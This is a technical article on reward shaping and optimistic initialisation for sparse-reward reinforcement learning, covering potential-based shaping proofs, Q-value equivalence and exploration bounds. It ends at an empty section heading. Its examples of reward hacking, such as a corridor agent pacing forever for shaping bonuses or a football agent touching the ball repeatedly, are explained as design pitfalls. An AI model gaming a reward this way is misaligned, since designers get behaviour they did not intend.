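# Reward shaping and optimistic rewards for exploration under sparse rewards, and their drawbacks

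## Why rare rewards are hard to learn from, and two ways to rewrite them

Reward shaping and optimistic rewards are two ways of altering the reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Engineers use them when the reward is sparse, meaning that it is nonzero only on success or at some other rare event. A robot that earns 1 point for opening a door and 0 for everything else has a sparse reward. Such a reward is easy to write and matches the task exactly, but an agent that never opens the door by luck has nothing to learn from.

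### The model and the learning rule

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy is one that earns the highest expected return, where the return is

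$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Each step of delay therefore slightly reduces a reward's weight. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. When the only reward is at the goal, this small difference is the only thing that makes a short route better than a long one. With no discounting, every route that reaches the goal is worth exactly 1.

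The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and acting well afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

An agent with the right Q-values need only pick the largest in each state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, gets there from a table of guesses. After every step it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

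The bracket is the difference between the new estimate of the step's value and the table's current entry for it, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference is added to the entry. When the reward and every entry in the table are 0, the bracket is also 0, so the agent learns nothing from the step.

The table is only as good as the agent's experience, so the agent has to choose between exploiting (taking the action with the best estimate, or acting greedily) and exploring (trying another action in case the estimate is wrong). The simplest compromise is the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, under which the agent acts greedily most of the time but picks a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) follows an older division between undirected exploration, which relies on chance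 alone, and directed exploration, which uses the agent's past experience to seek out less-visited actions. Epsilon-greedy is undirected and can fail badly when rewards are sparse.

### The returning corridor

An agent starts at one end of a corridor of $N$ cells. The action "right" moves it one cell further in, and "left" sends it back to the start from any cell. Reaching the last cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other step gives 0, and all Q-values start at zero.

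An agent that knew the layout would need $N$ steps. An agent that tosses a coin needs $N$ "rights" in a row. Write $T(N)$ for the number of steps this takes on average. The agent must first reach the last cell but one, which takes $T(N-1)$ steps, and then toss once more. Half the time the toss succeeds, and half the time the agent is back at the mouth with the whole job still to do:

$$T(N) = T(N-1) + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}T(N), \quad\text{so}\quad T(N) = 2\big(T(N-1)+1\big), \quad T(0)=0$$

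This gives 2, 6, 14 and 30 steps for one to four cells, and $2^{N+1}-2$ for $N$ cells. The average is 2,046 steps for ten cells and about 2.1 million for twenty, even though the shortest path across twenty cells takes only twenty steps.

Q-learning doesn't help before the first success, because every value in its table stays at zero until then. Koenig's doctoral thesis, *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (1997), shows that with a reward only at the goal and zero initial values, the algorithm amounts to a random walk, which can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. This assumes that the program breaks ties at random. If it always took the first action on its list, and that action were "left", the agent would stay at the start of the corridor forever.

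Even the first success raises only one entry, the one for stepping right from the second-to-last cell. The entry one cell further back stays at zero until the agent happens to make that step again, which takes a random walk another 1,022 steps on average in a ten-cell corridor.

How typical is the corridor? Much of the damage comes from the return to the mouth. If "left" moved the agent back by only one cell, the coin-tosser would need $N(N+1)$ steps on average, which is 110 for ten cells and 420 for twenty. Koenig has the general version of this: where the agent can undo every move in one step, a random walk reaches the goal in a number of steps that grows, at worst, like the number of actions times the greatest distance to the goal. Koenig also discusses a layout very like the corridor, under the name "reset state space", and knew of no real-world domain that resembled it. (Video games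 in which one slip restarts the level come fairly close.)

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) notes that deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network replaces the table, often relies on random exploration and often works, even though theory predicts exponential worst cases for it. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) tested MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. It found that in the ordinary version, the agent reliably discovers the goal unaided even when the only reward is at the top. A sparse reward therefore makes a task hard only when chance is unlikely to produce the whole successful sequence, as in the corridor.

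### When zero is a pessimistic guess

If rewards are never negative, an initial value of zero is the lowest value any action could have. Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, call this pessimistic initialisation. They point out that deep reinforcement learning usually has it by default, because common ways of initialising neural networks produce Q-values around zero.

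Their illustration has one state and two actions, one with a reward of 0.1 and the other with a reward of 1. Both value estimates start at zero, so a greedy agent picks its first action at random. The estimate for that action then rises above zero while the other stays at zero, so the agent repeats the same action forever. It therefore has an even chance of never trying the better action.

A little randomness fixes this small example. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and two actions, the agent tries the neglected action about once in twenty steps and soon learns its reward. The same fix fails badly in the corridor. Suppose "left" gives a reward of 0.01 and the agent has come to prefer it in every cell, as it naturally might before ever seeing the far end. The agent then steps right with probability 0.05, and the average wait for ten right steps in a row is $(20^{10}-1)/0.95$, or about 10.8 trillion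 steps. An agent that chooses by coin toss needs 2,046 on average. The small reward near the start, combined with low estimates for everything further away, has made the agent far worse at exploring than one that has learned nothing.

Whether initial values of zero are pessimistic depends on the rewards, though. If the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step, all true values outside the goal are negative, so zero is an overestimate and an untried action looks better than a tried one. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that either this change of reward or a change of initial values is enough to make goal-finding tractable in deterministic tasks that researchers had previously thought exponential. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*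 reports a similar effect in a version of MountainCar with an extended valley, where a reward of −1 per step gives the agent a signal on every transition, so exploration is no longer the bottleneck.

### Two remedies

In reward shaping, the designer adds a second reward $F$ to the task reward, so that the agent learns from $r + F$. $F$ reflects what the designer knows or believes about how to make progress. For example, it might reward the agent for getting nearer to the door or picking up the key. In the corridor, a small reward for each "right" would be enough. The agent's first step in the correct direction would then change the table, whereas without $F$ it had to complete ten such steps before anything changed. Shaping helps only to the extent that the designer's idea of progress is right. In a maze whose exit lies behind the starting point, a reward for moving in a straight line towards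 the exit would lead the agent into a wall.

Optimism requires much less knowledge. The designer sets an upper limit on the unknown rewards, and the agent values whatever it has not yet tried at that limit. If no step gives a reward above 1, the discounted return cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$, so a table of value estimates that starts there (optimistic initialisation) underrates no action at the start. Trying an action lowers its estimate towards the true value while the estimates for untried actions stay high, so a greedy agent goes on to try those. Later algorithms apply the same principle in other ways. R-max assigns the maximum reward to any action with too few trials, and upper confidence bounds add to each estimate a bonus that shrinks with use. In the corridor, an agent that tried "left" once in every cell, dropped it, and walked straight back each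 time would reach the end within $N(N+3)/2$ steps, which is 65 for ten cells and 230 for twenty. A real learner takes longer because it lowers its estimates gradually, but it no longer depends on a run of lucky moves to reach the end.

Rashid and colleagues add that the high values have to stay high until the agent tries the corresponding actions. They do in a table, where each entry changes only when the agent tries that action, but every update to a neural network can shift the estimates for actions the agent has never taken.

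### What can go wrong, and what would count as evidence

Shaping takes human labour. Somebody who understands the task has to work out what progress looks like, assign rewards to it, and check that those rewards help. Optimism needs less of this work, but the agent has to try a great many useless actions and find that they earn less than it predicted before its behaviour settles. On a physical robot, some of those actions break things.

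The other drawback is reward hacking, where the agent earns high reward through behaviour that the designer did not intend. Take the ten-cell corridor with $\gamma = 0.99$ and give the agent 0.1 for every "right", on top of the 1 for finishing. Walking straight to the end returns about 1.9, but walking nine cells, stepping left, and repeating this forever returns about 9.0. The best policy under the new reward therefore never reaches the goal, and a better learning algorithm would only find that policy sooner. Murphy describes the same fault in a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly rather than play. One remedy is to reward only changes in a "potential" assigned to each state, $F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, so that the agent loses by going back what it gained by going forward.

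A mathematical proof can establish whether rewriting the reward preserves the set of optimal policies, a property called policy invariance, for every task that meets the proof's assumptions. Proofs can also bound the number of steps a learner needs, but these bounds often describe the worst case, which may be very different from the task at hand. Nor can a proof establish how long it will take someone to find a useful potential function $\Phi$.

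Controlled experiments measure speed directly by running the same learner with and without the rewrite, but the results can depend on the task. Koenig compared two search methods, only one of which can need exponentially many steps in an unfavourable layout. On a sliding-tile puzzle they averaged 85,579 and 85,746 moves over 25,000 runs, and on an open 50-by-50 grid they averaged 2,874 and 2,830. Someone who tested only on these tasks would have concluded that the choice of method didn't matter. Experiments with shaping and optimism often use grids too, so they could miss similar differences.

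Reports of agents that went wrong, such as the simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles, show that a failure can happen and often explain the mechanism in detail. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, because people seldom write up a shaped reward that worked as intended. The most direct evidence of the labour involved comes from studies of how designers choose the numbers in a reward, how many attempts they need, and whether they notice when the result rewards the wrong thing. Tests of rewards written by AI models help show whether a machine can take over that work from experts. A fast-rising score in such a test is not enough, since the model wrote the scoring rule, so the experimenters also have to check the trained agent against the original sparse measure of success.

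## Proofs about potential-based shaping

In the ten-cell corridor, a bonus of 0.1 for every step to the right made endless pacing worth more than finishing. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies the added rewards that can never have this effect. An added reward computed from a potential leaves the optimal policies of every task unchanged, while any other added reward changes them in at least one task.

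### The theorem and why it holds

A potential $\Phi$ gives every state a number, normally a higher one the more promising the designer takes the state to be. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the shaping reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ has to be the discount factor that the learner itself uses. The theorem is that every policy that is optimal with the reward $R+F$ is also optimal with $R$ alone, and the other way round. It holds whatever numbers the designer picks, including foolish ones.

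To see why, follow an agent through any sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and add up its discounted shaping rewards:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots$$

Every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel (this is called a telescoping sum). After $N$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the number of states is finite, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ goes to zero as $N$ grows, so the total approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$ no matter what the agent does.

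So an agent that starts in $s$ and takes action $a$ collects its usual task reward, plus $-\Phi(s)$:

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping subtracts a state's potential from the value of every action in that state. If two actions are worth 5 and 3 and the state has a potential of 4, their shaped values are 1 and −1, so the first action is still better by 2.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gets to this equation from the definition of the Q-value instead. Start from $Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R + \gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')]$ and subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides. Then add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on the right and take it away again inside the maximum, which changes nothing:

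$$Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big]$$

The first three terms in the bracket are $R+F$, and $Q^*-\Phi$ appears on both sides. Therefore $Q^*-\Phi$ satisfies the equation that defines the Q-values of the shaped task. That equation has only one solution, so $Q^*-\Phi$ must be the shaped Q-values. Without discounting ($\gamma=1$), the argument also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state that the agent cannot leave and where it earns no further reward.

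Klassen adds that the subtraction works for any policy, not just an optimal one. A policy whose return is 0.1 below the best in the original task is also exactly 0.1 below the best in the shaped task. This is useful because few learners reach the exact optimum.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a third derivation, which makes it clearer what is special about this form of $F$. It uses the expected discounted number of times a policy visits each state. Every visit is either the start of an episode or an arrival from a previous state. Shaping adds $\gamma\Phi$ for each arrival and subtracts $\Phi$ for each departure, so over all visits these terms cancel except at the start. The total shaping reward is minus the average potential of the starting states, which no policy can influence. With other forms of $F$, the terms generally don't cancel, and an agent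 can increase this total by changing which states it visits.

The idea predates the 1999 paper. *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* (Porteus, 1975) studies, among other things, ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) credit Porteus with a result similar to that of Ng and colleagues, under the name "transformation method". The 1999 paper added a partial converse and used the result to explain known bugs in shaped rewards.

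### Three cells from the goal

An agent in a corridor starts three cells from the goal and can step forward, step back or stand still. The potential $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The first step forward takes the agent from a potential of −3 to −2, so it earns a shaping reward of $0.9\times(-2)+3 = 1.2$. The next step earns 1.1 and the last one 1.0. The discounted sum is $1.2 + 0.9\times1.1 + 0.81\times1.0 = 3$, which equals $-\Phi$ of the starting cell.

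The agent also receives a shaping reward for standing still, equal to $0.9\times(-3)+3 = 0.3$ per step. This reward compensates for delay. If the agent waits one step, the discounted value of the 3 it could earn by walking falls to 2.7, and the 0.3 makes up the difference. If it stands still forever, the discounted sum of its shaping rewards is $0.3/(1-0.9) = 3$, the same as for walking, so shaping gives it no reason to prefer standing still.

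If reaching the goal pays a task reward of 1, four ways of behaving compare as follows.

| Behaviour | Shaping rewards | Their discounted sum | Discounted task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3 | 0.81 |
| Stand still once, then walk | 0.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 3 | 0.729 |
| Step back and forward for ever | −0.6, 1.3, −0.6, 1.3, … | 3 | 0 |
| Stand still for ever | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, … | 3 | 0 |

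Only the last column tells the behaviours apart, and it is the column that was there before anyone added a potential.

Parr (2024) notes in *Shaping*, a lecture on the subject, that people sometimes leave out the discount factor inside $F$. The omission can be harmless, but it can also change the best policy. Let the potential be 10 minus the distance to the goal in every cell except the goal, where it is 0. The cell next to the goal then has a potential of 9. If the designer uses $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, standing still in that cell gives a reward of 0, while finishing gives $1-9 = -8$, so the best policy is to stop there and never finish. With a discount factor of 0.9 in $F$, standing still gives −0.9 a step, for a discounted total of −9, and finishing still gives −8. Finishing is now better by 1, the true task reward.

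### Why no other form is safe everywhere

The course notes *Inverse RL* state the converse half of the theorem as follows. If the added reward $F$ does not come from a potential, then there exist some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original one. This is easy to misread as a claim that any such $F$ ruins every task.

We can prove such a statement by building the task. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 2 for the step from state A to a landmark B, and nothing for any other step. The agent can go from A to an end state C either directly or through B. If the bonus came from a potential, both routes would collect the same total shaping reward. Here the direct route collects 0 and the detour collects 2, which is not discounted because the bonus comes on the first step. Suppose also that the task reward is 1 for the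 direct route and 0 for the detour. The direct route is then better without shaping, by 1 to 0, but the detour is better with shaping, by 2 to 1.

In general, if two routes between the same states collect different amounts of shaping, we can make the route with less shaping optimal for the task by giving its first step a task reward of half the difference. Adding the shaping then makes the other route optimal. If all routes between the same states collect equal shaping, $F$ is potential-based, and the potential of a state is the negative of the shaping that the agent collects on its way from there to C.

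Ng and colleagues say in their abstract that other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". Someone who works on one known task has already made many such assumptions, and so has more freedom in choosing a bonus. Suppose the bonus for every "right" in the ten-cell corridor is 0.01 instead of 0.1, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Walking straight to the end now returns about 1.01 and the endless loop about 0.90, so the optimal policy does not change, even though the bonus does not come from any potential. The loop returns more only if the bonus is above about 0.011. To know that 0.01 is safe, the designer has to know the size of the goal reward, the discount factor and the layout of the corridor.

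Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the full set of changes that leave one given task's optimal policies alone. A new reward $R'$ belongs to the set if some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every action, with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal under the old reward. This is a much larger set than the potential-based one. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, likewise prove that every non-trivial environment allows harmless shaping rewards that nobody could write as a difference of potentials. The trouble is in the condition itself, which mentions the optimal actions. A designer who could check it directly would already know what the agent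 is supposed to learn. (Forbes and colleagues get round this by using the learner's running estimates of the values instead, which are only as good as its training so far.) A potential needs no such knowledge to be safe, and this is the practical reason for accepting the narrower form.

### The same thing as a different starting table

Shaping can help an agent learn even though every behaviour collects the same total of it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011), a note that first appeared in 2003, explains how for agents that learn with a table. It compares two Q-learners that go through the same experiences with the same learning rate. The shaped learner receives $r+F$ and starts from a table $Q_0$. The unshaped learner receives only $r$ but starts from $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$. At every step, both learners change the same entry of their tables by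 the same amount.

The proof goes by induction. At the outset neither table has changed. Suppose that up to some point the two tables have undergone the same changes, and write $\Delta Q$ for those changes. The shaped learner's next correction (before it multiplies by the learning rate) is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q_0(s',a')+\Delta Q(s',a')\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Delta Q(s,a)$$

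The unshaped learner's correction is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q_0(s',a')+\Phi(s')+\Delta Q(s',a')\big] - Q_0(s,a) - \Phi(s) - \Delta Q(s,a)$$

In the second expression, $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action $a'$, so we can move it outside the maximum as $\gamma\Phi(s')$, and the two corrections are equal. In the three-cell corridor, the shaped learner's first step forward produces a correction of 1.2. The unshaped learner, whose table starts at −3, −2 and −1, computes $0.9\times(-2)-(-3)$, which is also 1.2.

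The two tables therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state. The two agents will behave identically if they choose actions using only the differences between entries. Wiewiora calls such policies advantage-based. They include the greedy rule, $\epsilon$-greedy, and the softmax rule, which makes an action exponentially more likely the higher its entry. A rule such as "explore until some entry exceeds 5" depends on the entries' absolute size, so the agents could behave differently under it. The result also holds for close relatives of Q-learning, such as Sarsa, which updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

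For these learners, the only benefit of potential-based shaping is therefore a better initial guess at the values. Shaping changes which actions look good early on, and its influence fades as experience corrects the guess. For problems with a modest number of discrete states, Wiewiora advised initializing the value table with the potential and leaving the reward unchanged. Shaping may still be useful when states are continuous, because there may be no table to initialize and the designer can choose a potential that the learner's value function could not represent.

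It also follows that a potential can do the same harm as a bad initial guess. Suppose a greedy Q-learner in the three-cell corridor can only step forward or stand still, and its table starts at zero. With the minus-distance potential, it first chooses at random between two equal entries. If it stands still, it receives a shaping reward of 0.3 and never moves again, stuck on its first choice like the greedy agent in Rashid and colleagues' two-action example. It reaches the goal only if it first chooses to step forward in all three cells, which happens one time in eight. Without shaping, it would keep choosing at random and reach the goal after six steps on average.

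The equivalence explains this odd result. The shaped learner acts as if its table had started at −3, −2 and −1, in a task where no true value is below zero. This is pessimistic initialisation, and Wiewiora warns, citing Koenig and Simmons, that initial values below the true ones can make the time to find a goal exponential. Adding 4 to the potential of every cell except the goal fixes the problem here. Standing still then earns a shaping reward between −0.1 and −0.3 per step, and the agent wastes at most one step per cell on its first walk to the goal. Both potentials satisfy the theorem, and both rank the non-goal cells by closeness to the goal.

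Klassen and Parr both say the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, $V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a)$. With $\Phi=V^*$, the best action in any state has an expected shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action has a negative one, so an agent only needs to look one step ahead. Finding $V^*$ amounts to solving the task, so designers have to approximate it. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this for a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that an agent makes about 0.8 cells of progress per step, so they set the potential to minus the grid distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a harder grid, where the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, they scaled an estimate of the steps to the goal by the share of subgoals remaining. Both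 formulas are short, but writing them requires an understanding of the task's layout.

### Where an attempt ends

The telescoping sum had a leftover term, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, that vanished because the agent went on for ever. Most experiments stop an attempt when the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time, and then the term doesn't vanish. Grześ writes the shaped return of an attempt that stops after $N$ steps as

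$$G_{\text{shaped}} = G + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent has no control over $\Phi(s_0)$, but its actions help decide where and when the attempt ends, and so they affect $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$.

In Grześ's example, an agent in a state with a potential of 0 can move to either of two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second. With shaping, however, it receives $1000\gamma$ for the first and $100+10\gamma$ for the second, so it chooses the first whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Practically every application uses a higher discount factor.

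A nonzero potential at the goal can also change the best policy when there is only one goal. If the goal has a reward of 1 and a potential of −5, with $\gamma=0.9$, each attempt that reaches it gains 1 and then loses 4.5 through the leftover term, so the best policy is never to reach it.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends. Grześ had earlier suggested making the shaping *reward* of the final step zero, but reports in the 2017 paper that this fails because the states just before the terminal ones can have the same unequal potentials. Ng and colleagues had dealt with the shaping rewards for actions taken in a goal state, but not with the goal state's potential, which affects the shaping reward for the step into it. The rule also applies to time limits. If the experimenter stops every attempt after 1,000 steps, the state the agent is in at step 1,000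 counts as terminal for that attempt and needs a potential of zero, even though it may keep its ordinary potential whenever the agent only passes through it.

Setting the potential to zero at the end can make the reward for entering the goal negative. If the goal reward is 1 and the potential has risen to 9 just before the last step, the agent receives $1-9=-8$ for that step. The optimum is still correct, but the learner receives a large penalty the first time it succeeds. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, avoid this by keeping the potential between 0 and 0.9 in tasks where the goal reward is 1, so that the reward for the final step is always positive.

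### Potentials that change, and tasks with several agents

The proofs so far take $\Phi$ to be fixed before learning starts. Often it isn't, particularly when a program learns the potential while the agent is training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the invariance survives if the shaping reward uses each state's potential as it stood when the agent arrived there:

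$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

Here $t$ is the time of arrival in $s$ and $t'$ the time of arrival in $s'$. The potential added when the agent enters a state is then the same value subtracted when it leaves, so the sum telescopes as before. If the program recalculated $\Phi(s)$ between arrival and departure, the two values would no longer match.

They tested this with potentials that never stop changing. An agent had to learn a route through a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, with −1 for every step and +100 at the goal. In one version, every state the agent entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the potential was a random number between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which on balance drew the agent away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 attempts each, the agents in both versions still learned the 41-step route. This is a counterexample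 to some researchers' earlier belief that an agent's learning couldn't converge until its reward did. But the agents in both versions took longer to learn the route than the agent without shaping.

Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold when the potential changes during training. Initial Q-values can include only the potentials at the start, and Devlin and Kudenko proved that no choice of initial Q-values reproduces the behaviour of an agent whose potential changes later. Dynamic shaping can therefore keep steering an agent's exploration partway through training, which initial Q-values cannot do.

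When several agents learn in the same environment, there may be no single best policy to preserve. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proves that potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria, even when each agent has its own potential, and that any other form of shaping changes the equilibria of at least one game. The proof sets the potential of terminal states to zero, and the result can fail without this condition. Grześ gives an example of a two-player game that ends after two moves, in which a large potential on an outcome that no sensible player would choose makes that outcome a new equilibrium.

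Shaping that preserves the set of equilibria can still influence which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tried a version of the same game. The first agent can choose a safe payoff of 5 or a gamble in which both agents get 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents learned to play for the 10 less than a tenth of the time. They did so more often with random potentials that never converged, even though these contained no information about how to coordinate. With or without shaping, the agents never settled on the mismatch, which is not an equilibrium.

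### Potentials over actions

Sometimes the designer's hint is about what to do rather than where to be. "Brake when the light is red" is awkward to express as a number for each state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the potential to pairs of a state and an action. With $a'$ as the action that the agent takes in $s'$, the shaping reward becomes

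$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

The sum telescopes once more, but what it leaves behind is $-\Phi(s,a)$, and this is no longer the same for every action. The agent has to add the potential back before it compares actions:

$$\pi^*(s) = \arg\max_a\big[Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) + \Phi(s,a)\big]$$

Suppose braking has a true value of 1.0 and accelerating 0.8, and the designer correctly recommends braking by giving it a potential of 0.5 and accelerating a potential of 0. The learned values will be 0.5 for braking and 0.8 for accelerating. An agent that acts directly on these values will accelerate, even though the advice was meant to favour braking. Adding the potentials back restores the true values of 1.0 and 0.8.

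This correction is easy to omit by mistake when the potential also changes over time. A published method for turning arbitrary advice into potentials started the action potentials at zero and omitted the correction because of a proof that it wasn't needed. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified the error in that proof.

### What the theorem leaves open

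The theorem compares policies by their final worth and does not address how soon a learner finds a good one. Parr says that a terrible potential can slow convergence and waste exploration, but that the damage is limited because the optimal policy does not change. Müller and Kudenko use the same reasoning to justify learning a potential from the judgements of a small, error-prone vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text as input). They argue that mistakes in those judgements only reduce the gain in speed. This is right in the long run, but the delay can be endless. In seven cases out of eight, the greedy agent in the three-cell corridor stood still for ever, even though its optimal policy was unchanged.

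Forbes and colleagues tested a more realistic case, the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose rewards are so rare that researchers use it as a standard test of exploration. Agents are often given a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, but this can change which policy is optimal. They tried three existing methods for converting such a bonus into a form that preserves the optimal policy, two of them based on potentials. None of the three did better than the unconverted bonus. One of the potential-based methods lets the agent collect bonuses during an attempt and subtracts the total at the very last step. This preserves the optimal policy, but the learner has to trace one huge correction back through a long game.

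The theorem also doesn't cover a learner that stops early. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies remain near-optimal, but this describes how the shaped task ranks policies, not which policy a partly trained agent has reached. When training time runs out, the agent acts on partly corrected estimates that still reflect much of the designer's first guess. If Devlin and Kudenko had stopped their maze agents before the estimates settled, the shaped agents would have taken longer routes than the unshaped one.

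Finally, shaping preserves the optimal policy for the task reward $R$, whether or not $R$ describes what the designer wanted. If a football agent's task reward includes a bonus for touching the ball, adding a potential for moving towards the opponents' goal won't stop it from touching the ball over and over, and can at most help it discover that behaviour sooner.

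## Proofs about optimistic rewards

Optimism keeps the agent from settling on what it already knows but, unlike a potential, doesn't guide it toward the goal. A proof about optimism therefore has to show that the agent will still find the goal in a reasonable time. The simplest proofs initialize the value table to zero and change the reward so that zero is an overestimate.

### A charge for every action

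In what Koenig calls the goal-reward representation, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. In the action-penalty representation, it receives a reward of −1 for every action until it reaches the goal. The shortest route is optimal under both, but a Q-learner whose table starts at zero behaves quite differently under the two.

In the returning corridor with three cells, "left" always leads back to the mouth. Suppose the agent breaks every tie by choosing "left", which would keep a goal-reward learner at the mouth forever. With a learning rate of 1 and no discounting, each step replaces one entry with −1 plus the highest entry for the state the agent reaches.

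| Step | Where the agent is | Action | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mouth | Left | −1 |
| 2 | Mouth | Right | −1 |
| 3 | Cell 1 | Left | −2 |
| 4 | Mouth | Left | −2 |
| 5 | Mouth | Right | −1 |
| 6 | Cell 1 | Right | −1 |
| 7 | Cell 2 | Left | −2 |
| 8 | Mouth | Right | −2 |
| 9 | Cell 1 | Right | −1 |
| 10 | Cell 2 | Right (goal) | −1 |

At step 3 the agent goes back to the mouth, whose best entry is already −1, so "left" in cell 1 falls to −2. "Right" in cell 1 is still at 0, so the agent takes it on its next visit. If the agent starts again from the mouth with the same table, it needs 4 steps on the second attempt, 6 on the third and 3 on every attempt after that. By then the entries for "right" have reached their true values of −3, −2 and −1. The entry for "left" in cell 2 is still −2, although its true value is −4, but the agent never has to correct it because "right" is already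 better.

In a ten-cell corridor, the same learner with the same unhelpful tie-breaking rule reaches the goal after 90 steps, while a learner that chooses each move by coin toss needs 2,046 on average.

In general, entries start at or above their true values and never fall below them. If a step doesn't lower the entry for the action just taken, it must have led to a state whose best entry is one higher than that of the state before. No entry can exceed zero, so the agent can't go on for long without lowering an entry. In a task with $n$ states where no two actions in a state have the same effect, there are at most about $n^2$ entries, and each can fall by at most about $n$. The number of steps to the goal therefore grows at worst like $n^3$.

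Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map* (1993), give this bound for deterministic tasks in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and show that it is tight. In their layout, each state has one action that leads forward and others that lead back to every earlier state. Any agent that starts without a map can need $(n^3-n)/6$ steps there, because it may try every backward action first. That is 1,330 steps for 20 states and 166,650 for 100. A random walk in a returning corridor of 100 cells would take about $2.5\times10^{30}$ steps. Their 1996 paper gives tight bounds for Q-learning and a close relative, and shows that these bounds depend on properties of the layout.

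Remembering where each action led can still save many steps. In another of the 1993 layouts, a Q-learner can need 62,475 steps when there are 101 states. An agent that tries new actions in the same order, but uses this memory to take the shortest known route to the next untried action, needs at most 3,974.

### Shifting every reward by a constant

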